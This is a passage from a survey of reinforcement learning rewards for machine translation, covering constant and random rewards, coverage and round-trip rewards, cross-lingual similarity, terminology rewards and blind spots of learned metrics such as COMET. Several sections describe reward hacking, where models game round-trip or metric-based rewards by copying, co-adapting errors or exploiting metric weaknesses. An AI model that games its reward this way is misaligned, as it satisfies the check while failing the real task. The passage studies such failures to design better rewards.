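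The third argument is about how BLEU could rise anyway. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and every translation receives a reward of 1. A REINFORCE step raises the network's raw score for that word by 0.1 units when the model samples it, and lowers the score by 0.9 when the model samples another word. The average change is zero, but nine steps in ten raise the score, and in translation the same context rarely occurs more than a few times. Over a short training run, the most likely words therefore tend to become even more likely, whatever the reward. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect, and earlier work on language modelling had found that a more peaked distribution can improve output by itself.

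A German–English Transformer scored 30.31 BLEU before reinforcement learning. It reached 30.73 with a reward based on BLEU and 30.72 with a constant reward of 1. Subtracting a constant from the reward to make its average zero prevented any learning, although in theory this should have helped.

This result cannot explain the fall in hallucinations that Wang and Sennrich found. They used MRT, where a constant reward produces no update, and Choshen and colleagues saw only a small peakiness effect when they simulated MRT. In their own translation experiment, Choshen and colleagues also gained just 0.4 BLEU and did not check accuracy.

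### The reply

*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) repeated the constant-reward test in two settings. In one, a model already trained on translated TED talks received rewards on the same talks. In the other, a model trained on 3.9 million German–English sentence pairs from WMT received rewards on the talks, which were new to it. The table gives BLEU on TED talks at a beam size of 5, averaged over three runs for each reinforcement method.

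| Training | Model trained on TED | Model trained on WMT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| The same, rewards rescaled to between −0.5 and 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| The same, minus the average past reward | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| MRT, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on the human translations | – | 29.38 |

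No method gained much on familiar data. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that this is why Choshen and colleagues saw no difference between the two rewards. The difference was large in the new domain. Neither the constant reward nor self-training, in which the model learns from its own translations without a reward, helped there. With a tenth of the learning rate, each gained only about 0.1 BLEU.

The constant reward also made the model more peaked than the BLEU reward did, raising the average probability of the most likely word by 115% compared with 89%. Peakedness alone therefore cannot account for the gains. It may still contribute, because among the runs with informative rewards, the more peaked models tended to score higher in the new domain.

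Rescaling, like subtracting a baseline, makes some rewards negative, so training can also make bad translations less likely. MRT has the same advantage.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied how randomly the model sampled. On familiar data, more random sampling moved more of the correct words out of the lowest ranks, so unlikely words can rise in rank. But it reduced the gain in the new domain from 2.3 to 1.2 BLEU, while less random sampling increased it to 3.5. They agree with Choshen and colleagues that reinforcement learning needs a reasonable starting model.

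Their experiments show that an informative reward can make a large difference to BLEU. They do not show what reduced the hallucinations, partly because the rewards and the test data came from the same domain, so a model could learn from the rewards how TED talks are usually translated. Wang and Sennrich's models received rewards only on medical text and still improved on laws and subtitles, which fits their explanation that the models became better at recovering from their own mistakes. Neither Kiegeland and Kreutzer nor Choshen and colleagues counted hallucinations.

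### Random rewards and language models

A similar dispute has since arisen over language models that solve mathematical problems. GRPO makes no update when all rewards in a group are equal, so researchers use random rewards, which differ within a group but carry no information. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on a newer test.

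Random rewards may have helped because GRPO's clipping strengthens habits the model already had, or because the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo-2 responded differently to the same outputs and random rewards, so the effect depends partly on the model. In the controlled experiments of *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), however, random rewards made models less peaked and much less capable when the training prompts were varied.

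Feng and colleagues used models from the same Qwen2.5 family for translation, so the question applies there too. No one appears to have published a random-reward control for translation with language models. The nearest substitute is an experiment in *PAMT* (2026), which rewards both the model's intermediate reasoning and the quality of its final translation. BLEU was 24.45 without reinforcement learning, 29.83 with the full method, and 24.94 with only the quality reward removed. On this test, sampling and updating improved BLEU only slightly without the quality reward.

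Comparisons between rewards also suggest that the choice of reward matters. Feng and colleagues found that BLEU and COMETKiwi moved the same model in different directions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026), Tibetan–Chinese models with identical data and settings scored 0.72 on semantic similarity when the reward measured similarity of meaning and 0.64 when it was BLEU. Both rewards also included a check on the output language. The semantic similarity score favours the first reward because the two measure much the same thing.

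*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) also supports the claim that a model must already be able to produce something close to the right answer. It trained a small Qwen3 model on languages the model did not know, rewarding chrF overlap with the reference translation. With a dictionary, example sentences and grammar notes in the prompt, the reward reached 0.68. With the same reward function and amount of training but none of these materials, it levelled off at 0.29, close to the untrained model's level.

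The results in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) may conflict with this less than they first seem to. The researchers applied GRPO to NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, in 13 languages, and the gains tended to be largest where the model had been weakest. The largest gain was 5.03 points of chrF++, a variant of chrF, for Traditional Chinese. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute the low starting score there partly to the model confusing Traditional with Simplified Chinese. In such cases the correct character may already be among the model's top choices, and Choshen and colleagues would also expect reinforcement learning to work there.

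## Rewards that check what was carried over from the source

BLEU and chrF measure accuracy only by comparing a translation's wording with that of a human translation. Several research groups have tried to reward accuracy more directly, by testing whether the translation keeps the content of the source. Each reward penalises some of the errors in the leaflet example but misses others.

### Coverage of the source words

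Kong and colleagues designed a reward against omissions. When a translation network writes a word, its attention mechanism gives every source word a weight, which controls how much that word contributes. The method links each word of the translation to the source word with the highest weight. A source word counts as covered if at least one word of the translation links to it. The program finds the covered words for the model's translation and, by running the human translation through the same network, for the human one. If C_gen and C_ref are these two sets, the score is

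coverage difference ratio = 1 − |C_ref \ C_gen| / |C_ref|

where C_ref \ C_gen contains the source words that only the human translation covers. In the news sentence about the 26-year-old driver, the human translation covers seven source words. The machine translation, which leaves out the rescue, covers four of them, so the ratio is 1 − (7 − 4)/7 = 0.57. Taking the human translation as the standard avoids a penalty for source words that need no counterpart.

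The ratio can serve directly as the reward in REINFORCE. In the full method, a second network, the discriminator, learns to predict the ratio from the source and the translation. Its prediction becomes the reward. The translation model and the discriminator train in turns. Kong and colleagues argue that the prediction is smoother than the ratio, which can change with small shifts in attention. They also kept likelihood training for half of the batches.

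The next table gives their Chinese–English results. Two people rated the adequacy of 100 translations per system from 1 (unrelated to the source) to 5 (fully equivalent). In the third row, the discriminator learned only to tell human translations from machine ones.

| Reward | BLEU | Coverage ratio | Human adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood training) | 36.76 | 0.68 | 3.31 |
| BLEU, with MRT | 37.92 | – | – |
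| Discriminator without the ratio | 37.59 | 0.71 | 3.57 |
| Coverage ratio | 38.02 | 0.75 | 3.69 |
| Discriminator predicting the ratio | 38.42 | 0.80 | 3.79 |

This is some of the better evidence in the field, because people judged adequacy separately and their ratings rose with the reward. The correlation between the ratio and the ratings was 0.64. But over half of the improvement (0.26 of 0.48 points) also appeared with a discriminator that did not measure coverage. The raters did not score the MRT system, so the experiment cannot show that a coverage reward makes translations more adequate than a BLEU reward does.

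The ratio detects little other than omissions. If attention in the leaflet sentence follows the meaning, translation A covers eight of the nine German tokens, all except "Sie", which has no English counterpart here. C, which omits the warning, covers four of those eight and scores 0.5. B scores 1 because its "50" links to the German "15", and a mistranslated number still counts as covered. Additions aren't penalised either. The formula subtracts only missing words, and since every word of the translation links to some source word, extra words can increase coverage but not reduce it.

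A further weakness is that the reward relies on the attention of the model being trained. If "daily" came to link to "Alkohol", "Alkohol" would count as covered without being translated, and the reward would rise. The human ratings suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. Still, the ratio can be generous, as one of the published successes shows. The Chinese sentence reports that Steve Case, chairman of AOL Time Warner, will resign in May and considers this best for the company. The likelihood-trained model left out the last part and scored 0.56. The new model included it and scored 0.88, although its translation never names Case.

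### Translating back

Another way to test for missing content is to translate the output back and compare the result with the original. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, turned this into a reward that needs no human translations. A forward model translates a sentence x into y. A language model, trained only on text in the target language, scores how natural y is, and a backward model gives the probability of recovering x from y. The reward is

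r = α × log P_LM(y) + (1 − α) × log P_back(x | y)

Training updates both translation models and also runs the game in the other direction, starting from sentences in the second language. *Zero-Shot Dual Machine Translation* (2018) later combined the same two rewards in a single multilingual model.

Xia and colleagues first trained their English and French models on paired sentences, then gradually replaced the pairs with unpaired news text. With 1.2 million pairs, a tenth of the available data, dual learning raised English–French BLEU from 25.32 to 28.73. It raised French–English BLEU from 22.27 to 27.50, about what ordinary training achieved with all 12 million pairs.

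The reward measures whether x can be recovered from y, which is possible even when y is not a translation. In the simplest case, the forward model returns the German leaflet sentence unchanged instead of translating it into English, and a backward model that also copies its input recovers the original perfectly. A backward model trained on English input might handle German badly at first, but dual learning trains it to recover x from whatever the forward model outputs, and copying is easy to learn.

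The language model should give the copy a low score, since German is improbable as English. But Xia and colleagues set α to 0.005, which gives the backward model 199 times as much weight as the language model. Suppose the English language model gives the copy a log-probability of −100 and A one of −25, while the backward model gives log-probabilities of −1 for recovering the German from the copy and −8 for recovering it from A. The copy's reward is then about −1.5 and A's about −8.1. For A to earn the higher reward, the language model would have to score the copy nearly 1,400 units below A.

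This follows from the formula, but Xia and colleagues do not report any copying. Their models could already translate, and training used only the two most probable outputs for each sentence, so those outputs would seldom have included a copy. The gains in one-way BLEU also rule out frequent copying.

The same reasoning applies to subtler errors. If the forward model always wrote 50 for 15 and the backward model always turned 50 back into 15, the round trip would reproduce the source perfectly. A round trip reliably penalises only lost information, such as the missing warning in C, which the backward model could only guess. It may also penalise accurate translations such as "Take 15 mg once a day and avoid alcohol", which would probably return as a different German sentence.

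Something like this may have happened in the experiment. With the smaller data set, BLEU between the English originals and their round-trip versions rose by over 20 points, from 28.28 to 48.94, while one-way BLEU for English–French rose by 3.4. The two gains are not strictly comparable, because a correct French translation can differ from the reference, whereas a perfect round trip matches the original exactly. But the gap suggests that the models partly adapted to each other's output. In one example, about a company's liquefied natural gas "schemes" in Australia, the model translated "schemes" as "systèmes" before dual learning and "régimes" afterwards. "Régimes" is a poor choice for industrial projects, but the backward model translated both words as "systems".

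### Evidence that reconstruction tracks adequacy

The best evidence from human evaluation for the idea comes from a related method that does not use reinforcement learning. In *Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016) added a component to rebuild the source from the translation network's internal states. They trained the network to maximise the likelihood of the human translation plus the log-probability of rebuilding the source. They then used the same sum to choose among finished candidate translations.

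Two evaluators judged translations of 200 Chinese sentences. The reconstruction score had a correlation of about 0.5 with their adequacy ratings and 0.3 with their fluency ratings, so it measured adequacy more than fluency, though loosely. The share of source words that the system failed to translate fell only from 18.2% to 16.2%, and the share it translated more than once fell from 3.9% to 2.4%.

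Reconstruction had a larger effect on how the system chose among candidates. As the beam grew from 10 to 1,000 partial translations, ranking by likelihood alone produced shorter and shorter sentences. Average length fell from 29.9 words to 4.6, and BLEU fell from 35.46 to 1.38. With the reconstruction score added, average length stayed close to that of the human translations and BLEU rose slightly, to 37.77. The shortening is an extreme form of the preference for omissions described earlier for candidates A and C, and the reconstruction score corrects it because it depends on the whole source.

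Reconstructing the source from a model's hidden states makes the test easier to cheat, because those states can carry information that never appears in the translation. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that this kind of reconstruction could be "too easy", and that the reconstruction loss soon became insignificant. To prevent the network from simply memorising the input in its hidden states, the researchers reconstructed the source from translations instead.

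### Round trips with a multilingual model

*Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) uses GRPO to train the multilingual model NLLB-200 on round-trip translation. The model translates an English sentence into a language such as Wolof and then back into English. The reward is the chrF++ overlap between the original English and the back-translation. Training needs only English sentences, so the method suits languages with few translated texts.

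The 600-million-parameter version gained an average of 3.0 chrF++ points across six languages when translating from English, compared with 1.7 points from likelihood training on the same round trips without a reward. The larger gain did not come from copying the English, since copies would have lowered the overlap with human translations in Wolof or Central Aymara. Attia and Fikri also worried that the intermediate text might be nonsense, so they scored it with separate language models. The text became more probable in five of the six languages and very slightly less probable in Bhojpuri.

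In one Friulian example, a hallucination disappeared after training. The English quotes a woman on the importance of something "for a country from which we are separated by only two nations". The original model wrote that a minister said something must be done to make our identity grow, while the trained model followed the English closely. In another example, a speaker keeps dog treats on hand. The original model translated "treats" as "houses", and the trained one wrote "bells for the dogs". Attia and Fikri did not have speakers of these languages rate the output, so nobody knows how often training replaced one error with another.

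In a test on Central Aymara, Attia and Fikri scored the back-translated English with BLEURT, a learned metric, instead of chrF++. The reward rose, but the chrF++ of the Aymara translations collapsed. BLEURT compared only the original English with the back-translated English, so the reward did not depend directly on the Aymara text.

### Similarity of meaning across languages

A cross-lingual similarity score compares the source with the translation directly, without translating back into the source language. LaBSE is a network that turns a sentence in any language it supports into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors close together. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues averaged this score with COMETKiwi's to get the reward for their NLLB-200 experiments.

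They describe LaBSE as the part that guards against fluent but unfaithful translations. It should score D, which is unrelated to the source, well below A. A wrong dose is harder to detect, because one vector represents the whole sentence and changing a single digit may barely alter it. LaBSE also does not protect against copying. An exact copy of the source has the same vector as the source, so its similarity is 1, the highest possible. The Tibetan–Chinese experiments mentioned earlier combined their semantic reward with a check on the output language, which prevents the model from being rewarded for copying the source.

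Before training, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues tested how well each score ranked six candidate translations of the same sentence: a human translation, four increasingly damaged versions and a piece of nonsense. They used 50 sentences per language. The table shows the strength of the correlation between score and rank, where 1 is perfect.

| Language | LaBSE | COMETKiwi | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
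| Tibetan | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Yoruba | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Mean of all twelve languages except Tibetan | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Combining the scores clearly protects against the failure of either one, as in Tibetan. But the test is easier than scoring candidates during training, when they are the model's own samples and often differ in only a few words. The combined score was most accurate at ranking candidates in Arabic and Belarusian, yet the gains there were among the smallest, at 0.68 and 0.14 points of chrF++ for the larger model. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues did not train with COMETKiwi alone, so they have not shown that LaBSE kept the translations faithful.

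In Yoruba, the larger model gained 0.12 points of chrF++, while COMET-22, which compares the output with a human translation, fell slightly. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect reward hacking. In Tibetan, chrF++ fell from above 23 to below 2 during a run of 10,000 steps on news text. The researchers attribute this drop to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnified tiny differences once the samples for a sentence all scored nearly the same. Stopping training at the best point preserved a gain of 2.47 points for the smaller model.

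Bilingual speakers compared outputs in four languages from before and after training, without knowing which was which. One person judged 50 sentences per language. The rest of the judgements were ties.

| Language | Change in chrF++ | Preferred the trained model | Preferred the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | +3.94 | 68% | 8% |
| Bengali | +1.98 | 20% | 31% |
| Turkish | +0.91 | 42% | 42% |
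| Polish | +0.41 | 35% | 41% |

Only the Chinese result differs significantly from chance. It may be partly due to the confusion of Traditional with Simplified characters mentioned earlier, which a reader would notice at once. The judges chose whichever translation they thought was better overall, so the comparison does not isolate accuracy. It does show that a reader did not notice, or even disliked, the changes behind a gain of nearly two points in Bengali.

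### Terms, names and numbers

Scores for whole sentences can hide an error in one important word. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TAT-R1*, added a reward for individual terms. A word-alignment program links the words of the source to those of the human translation, and then to those of the model's translation. The method keeps only the links for nouns, because nouns usually allow fewer correct translations than other parts of a sentence. It then counts the noun pairs that the two translations share:

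noun reward = shared noun pairs / (words in the source + words in the output)

The denominator includes the output's length to stop the model from collecting matches by writing very long translations. Two smaller rewards each have a tenth of the weight. One favours putting nouns in the same order as the human translation, and the other favours mentioning the correct pairs in the model's written reasoning. The total also includes a COMET score, and an output in the wrong format gets zero.

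Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on about 16,000 Chinese–English pairs. They tested it on 500 English–German sentences with difficult terminology and measured the percentage of source terms whose expected German equivalent appeared in the translation.

| Training | Terminology accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.29 |
| Likelihood training | 0.08 |
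| COMET reward | 54.42 |
| COMET and BLEU | 54.91 |
| COMET and noun reward | 55.57 |
| COMET and all three alignment rewards | 56.42 |

The alignment rewards improved on the result with COMET alone by two points. The gain was modest, but it carried over to a language pair absent from the training data. Likelihood training on the same pairs made the model translate almost everything into Chinese instead of German, an extreme case of off-target output.

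The noun reward also shows that a precise check can miss what matters. In German, the leaflet sentence has nine tokens, counting the comma. Of these, "mg" and "Alkohol" are nouns, assuming the program classes the unit as a noun.

| Translation | Shared noun pairs | Noun reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 2 | 2/17 = 0.118 |
| B (50 mg) | 2 | 2/17 = 0.118 |
| C (no warning about alcohol) | 1 | 1/13 = 0.077 |
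| "Take 15 mg daily with alcohol" | 2 | 2/15 = 0.133 |

The omission in C lowers the reward, but the dose has no effect on it. The last translation tells the patient to take the medicine with alcohol, yet it gets the highest reward because leaving out "not" and the comma makes it shorter. Only the COMET score can then favour the correct translation.

Names are nouns, so the method covers them, although it would not match a valid alternative spelling. Numbers would need a separate rule. A program could extract the figures from the source and the translation and detect that 15 had become 50. It would also need to accept "fifteen", different decimal marks and converted units, or training would discourage correct translations. It would still miss a correct number attached to the wrong thing, such as an adult dose given as the dose for children.

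### Training against detected hallucinations

A detector of serious errors can also select training examples instead of supplying a reward. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) used ALMA-7B-R, a language model specialised in translation, to translate 2 to 10 million English news sentences into each of five languages. BLASER 2.0-QE, a quality estimation model, scored how closely each translation matched its source on a scale from 1 to 5, and they treated translations scoring 2.5 or less as hallucinations. This gave 8,470 cases for Chinese but only 673 for German.

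For each flagged sentence, the model produced 40 new translations. LaBSE selected the one closest to the source, and the pair entered the training data if the new translation passed the detector. The training loss for a preferred translation y₊ and a hallucinated one y₋ was, apart from a small adjustment for how far their scores differed,

−log σ(β × log [P(y₊ | x) / P(y₋ | x)]) − log P(y₊ | x)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term rewards a larger ratio between the two probabilities. The second is ordinary likelihood training on the preferred translation.

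This is preference training, not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The data includes the model's own mistakes, but the researchers collected them once, before training. During training, the model produces no new translations for a program to score, so it gets no feedback on errors it develops along the way.

Both terms of the loss were necessary. The average hallucination rate fell from 0.127% to 0.078% with the likelihood term alone, and to 0.005% with both terms. With the preference term alone, it rose to 3.6%, almost entirely because of Russian, where the detector flagged 83,836 of half a million translations. This is likely because the ratio can grow while the probabilities of the preferred translation and the hallucination both fall, as long as the hallucination's falls faster. The lost probability may then go to other bad outputs.

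On half a million new sentences per language, the average number of detected hallucinations fell from 599 to 24, a 96% reduction. General quality, measured by COMET models, dropped by a point, but mixing in the preference data from ALMA's original training recovered most of that loss. For French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the new training data, detections fell by 89%.

Tang and colleagues used the same detector to select the training pairs and to measure the result, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what BLASER flags. The reduction in detections was smaller, at 75%, when they used a stricter threshold that flagged about 1% of the original model's translations. The model also improved on a second detector, which looks for repeated phrases. This supports the result for one kind of hallucination, endless repetition, which made up 58% to 86% of the original cases, depending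 on the language.

Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones, but these were outputs of the original model. Tang and colleagues do not describe a similar check of translations that passed the detector after training. A fluent sentence with the wrong dose would be among those translations.

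## Factual errors that learned metrics miss

Several of the rewards above, including the noun reward, rely on a learned metric to detect errors such as a missing "not". Whether the metric detects them depends on what it learned from human ratings.

### From human ratings to a single score

Most learned metrics start from an encoder, a network that has already processed large amounts of text in many languages and turns sentences into vectors. COMET uses an encoder called XLM-R to compare the vectors of the source, the translation and the reference. Developers add a layer that outputs one number, M, and adjust the network to bring M close to the human rating h:

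loss = average of (M(source, translation, reference) − h)²

QE versions leave out the reference. In reinforcement learning, M is the reward.

This loss barely penalises a metric for missing rare errors. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one training translation in 500 contains a wrong number, and that raters deduct 0.5 for it on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring numbers then adds 0.5²/500 = 0.0005 to the metric's average loss. If individual ratings typically differ from the average opinion by 0.2, rater disagreement adds 0.2² = 0.04, which is 80 times as much. The encoder may make wrong numbers even harder to detect, because "15 mg" and "50 mg" occur in similar contexts and can therefore have similar vectors.

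Real ratings are indeed noisy. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, cite correlations of only 0.2 to 0.45 between annotators, even on WMT's high-quality MQM data. Their own metric learns from comparisons instead of absolute ratings. For two translations of the same source, with ratings h₊ and h₋, it minimises

−log σ(M(y₊) − M(y₋) − (h₊ − h₋))

where σ is the squeezing function described earlier. The loss is small when the better translation scores higher by more than the difference in ratings. Because only differences matter, the first version drove all its scores upwards, to an average of 17. A penalty on scores outside the range from −3 to 3 stopped this and raised average agreement with human judgements by seven percentage points.

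A single score also combines accuracy with fluency. Shayegh and colleagues measured how much each contributes by comparing translations that had the same fluency penalty but different accuracy penalties, and vice versa. COMET-22 fell by about 0.010 for each accuracy penalty point and 0.006 for each fluency point. At that rate, a typical major accuracy error, worth five points, lowers the score by 0.05, and avoiding about eight minor fluency errors offsets this. For COMETKiwi, the rates were 0.007 and 0.003, so it would take about twelve. These metrics therefore do respond to accuracy errors on average, but the problem is errors that lower the score much less than average, as a changed digit may.

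### Numbers, names and wrong languages

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, searched for such errors by using COMET to select among many samples from a translation model. Translations that COMET overrates are likely to be selected, so the selections reveal its weaknesses. In English–German and German–English, COMET was not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names. If two samples of the leaflet sentence differ in both dose and phrasing, the phrasing may determine which one scores higher. They also trained COMET on additional synthetic examples, but this did not fully remove the weakness. Reinforcement learning raises the same concern because it also favours translations that the metric overrates.

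ACES, a collection of challenge sets from 2022, covers a wider range of errors. It spans 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of error, and each example contains a correct translation and an incorrect one. A metric's score is the share of examples in which it rates the correct translation higher, minus the share in which it does not. A score of 0.5 means the metric is right 75% of the time, and a negative score means it is wrong more often than right. The table gives results that Tan and Monz report for four of the ten error categories.

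| Metric | Addition | Omission | Mistranslation | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.75 | 0.44 | −0.23 | 0.66 |
| COMET-22 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.57 | −0.32 |
| COMETKiwi-22 (no reference) | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.63 | −0.36 |
| MetricX (13 billion parameters) | −0.10 | 0.53 | 0.58 | −0.32 |
| ReMedy (9 billion parameters) | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| The same, no reference | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.04 |

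COMET-22 detects most omissions but scores the mistranslation above the correct translation in more than one case in five. ReMedy does so in about one in seven. Additions are harder to detect for every learned metric in the table, and the large MetricX model gives the higher score to the translation with the addition slightly more often than to the correct one. Using it as a reward could lead a translation model to insert "North Korea's" where the source names no country. These figures are averages over several kinds of error, so the mistranslation score does not show how a metric handles numbers.

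COMET-22, COMETKiwi-22 and MetricX also score the wrong-language translation above the correct one about two times in three. Tan and Monz find this unsurprising, because the two can have the same meaning. COMETKiwi-22 is also weak on untranslated text, at 0.23. The language check in the Tibetan–Chinese experiments therefore looks like a necessary part of the reward. BLEU has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It easily detects a wrong-language translation, which shares few words with the reference, but more often than not it scores the mistranslation above the correct translation.

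A score built to grade ordinary translations is evidently not the best detector of complete hallucinations, even though output unrelated to the source ought to be easier to catch. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins compared detection methods on their annotated translations. The best method that needed no reference was the translation model's own probability for its output, which outperformed COMET-QE, an earlier quality estimation metric. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) improved on this by measuring how much the source contributed to each prediction, which doubled detection accuracy for the most severe hallucinations. Cross-lingual sentence similarity worked better still, which supports the use of LaBSE alongside COMETKiwi.

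### Newer metrics and language-model judges

Instead of training a metric, developers can ask a general-purpose LLM to grade translations. LLM judges compare whole systems well but individual translations less well. In the results that Tan and Monz compiled for WMT 2022, GPT-4 ranked pairs of systems correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 82.8% for COMET-22. On pairs of individual translations, GPT-4 scored 55.6% and COMET-22 scored 54.5%. This second measure also requires a metric to recognise ties, so 50% is not the chance level. On the 2024 data, an LLM judge scored 57.6% on individual translations, the same as XCOMET, while MetricX-24 scored 58.5% and ReMedy 60.2%.

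*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking translation systems, but older metrics with access to a reference translation did better on individual segments. Marking the exact location of errors remained difficult. The results on individual segments matter more for reinforcement learning, which rewards translations one at a time.

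*XQ-MEval* (2026) tested seven metrics, including COMET, XCOMET, MetricX and their reference-free counterparts, on translations with known errors. The researchers took 102 English sentences with human translations into nine languages and had GPT-4o insert major errors: additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated passages. Native speakers removed unsuitable cases, and the researchers combined the rest to produce translations with zero to five major errors each. The metrics' scores had a correlation with known quality of 0.83 to 0.90 for groups of translations that simulated whole systems, but 0.32 to 0.48 for individual translations.

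Part of the low correlation comes from differences between languages. In one example, three translations into different languages each contained one major error, but COMET gave them clearly different scores. GRPO largely avoids this problem because each group contains translations into only one language. But REINFORCE with one baseline for a multilingual batch would reinforce translations into the languages that the metric scores higher and discourage the rest, regardless of their errors.

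Tan and Monz also used ReMedy to train a translation model, ALMA-13B, with contrastive preference optimisation (CPO). The CPO loss has nearly the same form as the one Tang and colleagues used against hallucinations, and ALMA-13B is a larger model from the same family as theirs. The metric ranked translations by a human, GPT-4 and ALMA, and the model learned to prefer the best one. Replacing XCOMET with ReMedy raised BLEU on the WMT 2022 test set from 28.6 to 29.8 and COMET-22 from 85.6 to 85.9. Even the XCOMET score rose by 0.1, so the gain did not come from testing with the same metric that guided training, which can inflate results. But these are all automatic scores, and a gain of 0.3 on COMET-22 is little evidence that the model makes fewer errors such as wrong doses.

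### Accuracy and fluency in conflict

Flamich and colleagues showed in 2025 that optimising a translation system for accuracy eventually makes its output less fluent, and that optimising for fluency eventually makes it less accurate. Shayegh and colleagues show that metrics have a similar tradeoff. When one system is more accurate and another more fluent, no single score can match both the accuracy ranking and the fluency ranking.

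To see how much the training ratings matter, they built several metrics with the same design as MetricX. One learned from all MQM errors, one only from accuracy errors, and one only from fluency errors. The fluency metric had no access to the source or reference. The table compares these metrics with two existing ones and with the total human penalty. The middle column covers pairs of systems in which one is more accurate and the other more fluent, and the last column covers pairs in which the same system is better on both.

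| Score | Prefers the more accurate system | Correct when one system is better on both |
|---|---|---|
| Total human penalty | 86% | 100% |
| COMETKiwi-22 XXL | 78% | 92% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% | 94% |
| MetricX design, all errors | 58% | 93% |
| MetricX design, accuracy errors only | 65% | 93% |
| MetricX design, fluency errors only | 22% | 84% |

Removing fluency errors from the ratings made the metric rank the more accurate system higher more often, but only by seven percentage points. In 35% of the conflicts, it still ranked the more fluent but less accurate system higher. Shayegh and colleagues did not use this metric as a reward, although it seems an obvious candidate.

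The last row shows that a metric can rank 84% of the easier pairs correctly without using the source, because fluent systems are usually also accurate. Such a metric would be worthless as a reward for faithfulness, since it could score "Store the tablets in a dry place" as highly as the correct translation of the leaflet sentence. Researchers choosing a reward therefore can't take good agreement with human rankings as proof that a metric checks the content.

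The choice of test systems also affects which metric appears best. In the WMT data, systems' average penalties vary more for accuracy (variance 0.36) than for fluency (0.12), so the official ranking mostly reflects accuracy and favours metrics that do the same. Shayegh and colleagues built a more balanced test by rearranging existing translations into artificial systems. One system received the most accurate available translation of every sentence, the next received the second most accurate, and so on. They built another set in the same way for fluency. On the original data, COMETKiwi-22 XXL ranked first of 13 metrics and the MetricX design trained on all errors ranked seventh. On the balanced data, COMETKiwi-22 XXL fell to seventh and the MetricX design rose to third.

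The same applies to a group of samples during training. If a model already translates accurately, most of its samples will differ in wording but few will differ in content. Most comparisons will then depend on fluency, even if the metric gives accuracy more weight.

### How training changes what the metric scores

A metric's average accuracy can hide large differences between types of text. Deviyani and Diaz (2025) illustrate this in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* with two imaginary metrics that are both right 70% of the time on average. One is right 70% of the time in each of three settings, while the other is right 90% of the time in two of them and 30% in the third. If the third setting is the one that matters, the second metric is much worse than guessing.

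One study tested real metrics by making four damaged versions of each translation, using small changes such as deleting a random word, swapping two words or having a language model alter the text. "Local accuracy" is the share of comparisons in which the metric scores the original above the damaged version, calculated separately for each translation system or level of quality. For every metric, local accuracy varied significantly between systems, and so did the ranking of the metrics. For English–German, it was low for poor translations and rose almost linearly as quality improved.

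Tan and Monz saw a related weakness when they compared English–German models at several stages of training. Their own metric clearly separated the early versions, which scored between 1 and 16 BLEU, but XCOMET and MetricX did not. This is a problem for reinforcement learning in languages where the model starts out weak, because the reward is least informative while the translations are still poor.

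The experiment does not support the conclusion that a metric becomes more reliable as training improves the translations. Deviyani and Diaz point out that damage to a good translation is easy to notice, while a bad translation is hard to make clearly worse. They add that a strong system would rarely produce a sentence with a missing word. The errors that matter late in training are the ones a strong model still makes.

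Reinforcement learning also leaves behind the errors that the metric misses. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 translations contain a wrong number and the metric penalises 90 of them. If training eliminates those 90 errors, the translations improve a great deal, but the share of wrong numbers that the metric detects falls from 90% to zero. Further training does not reward correcting the remaining ten, and it will make such errors more common if their wording happens to score well.

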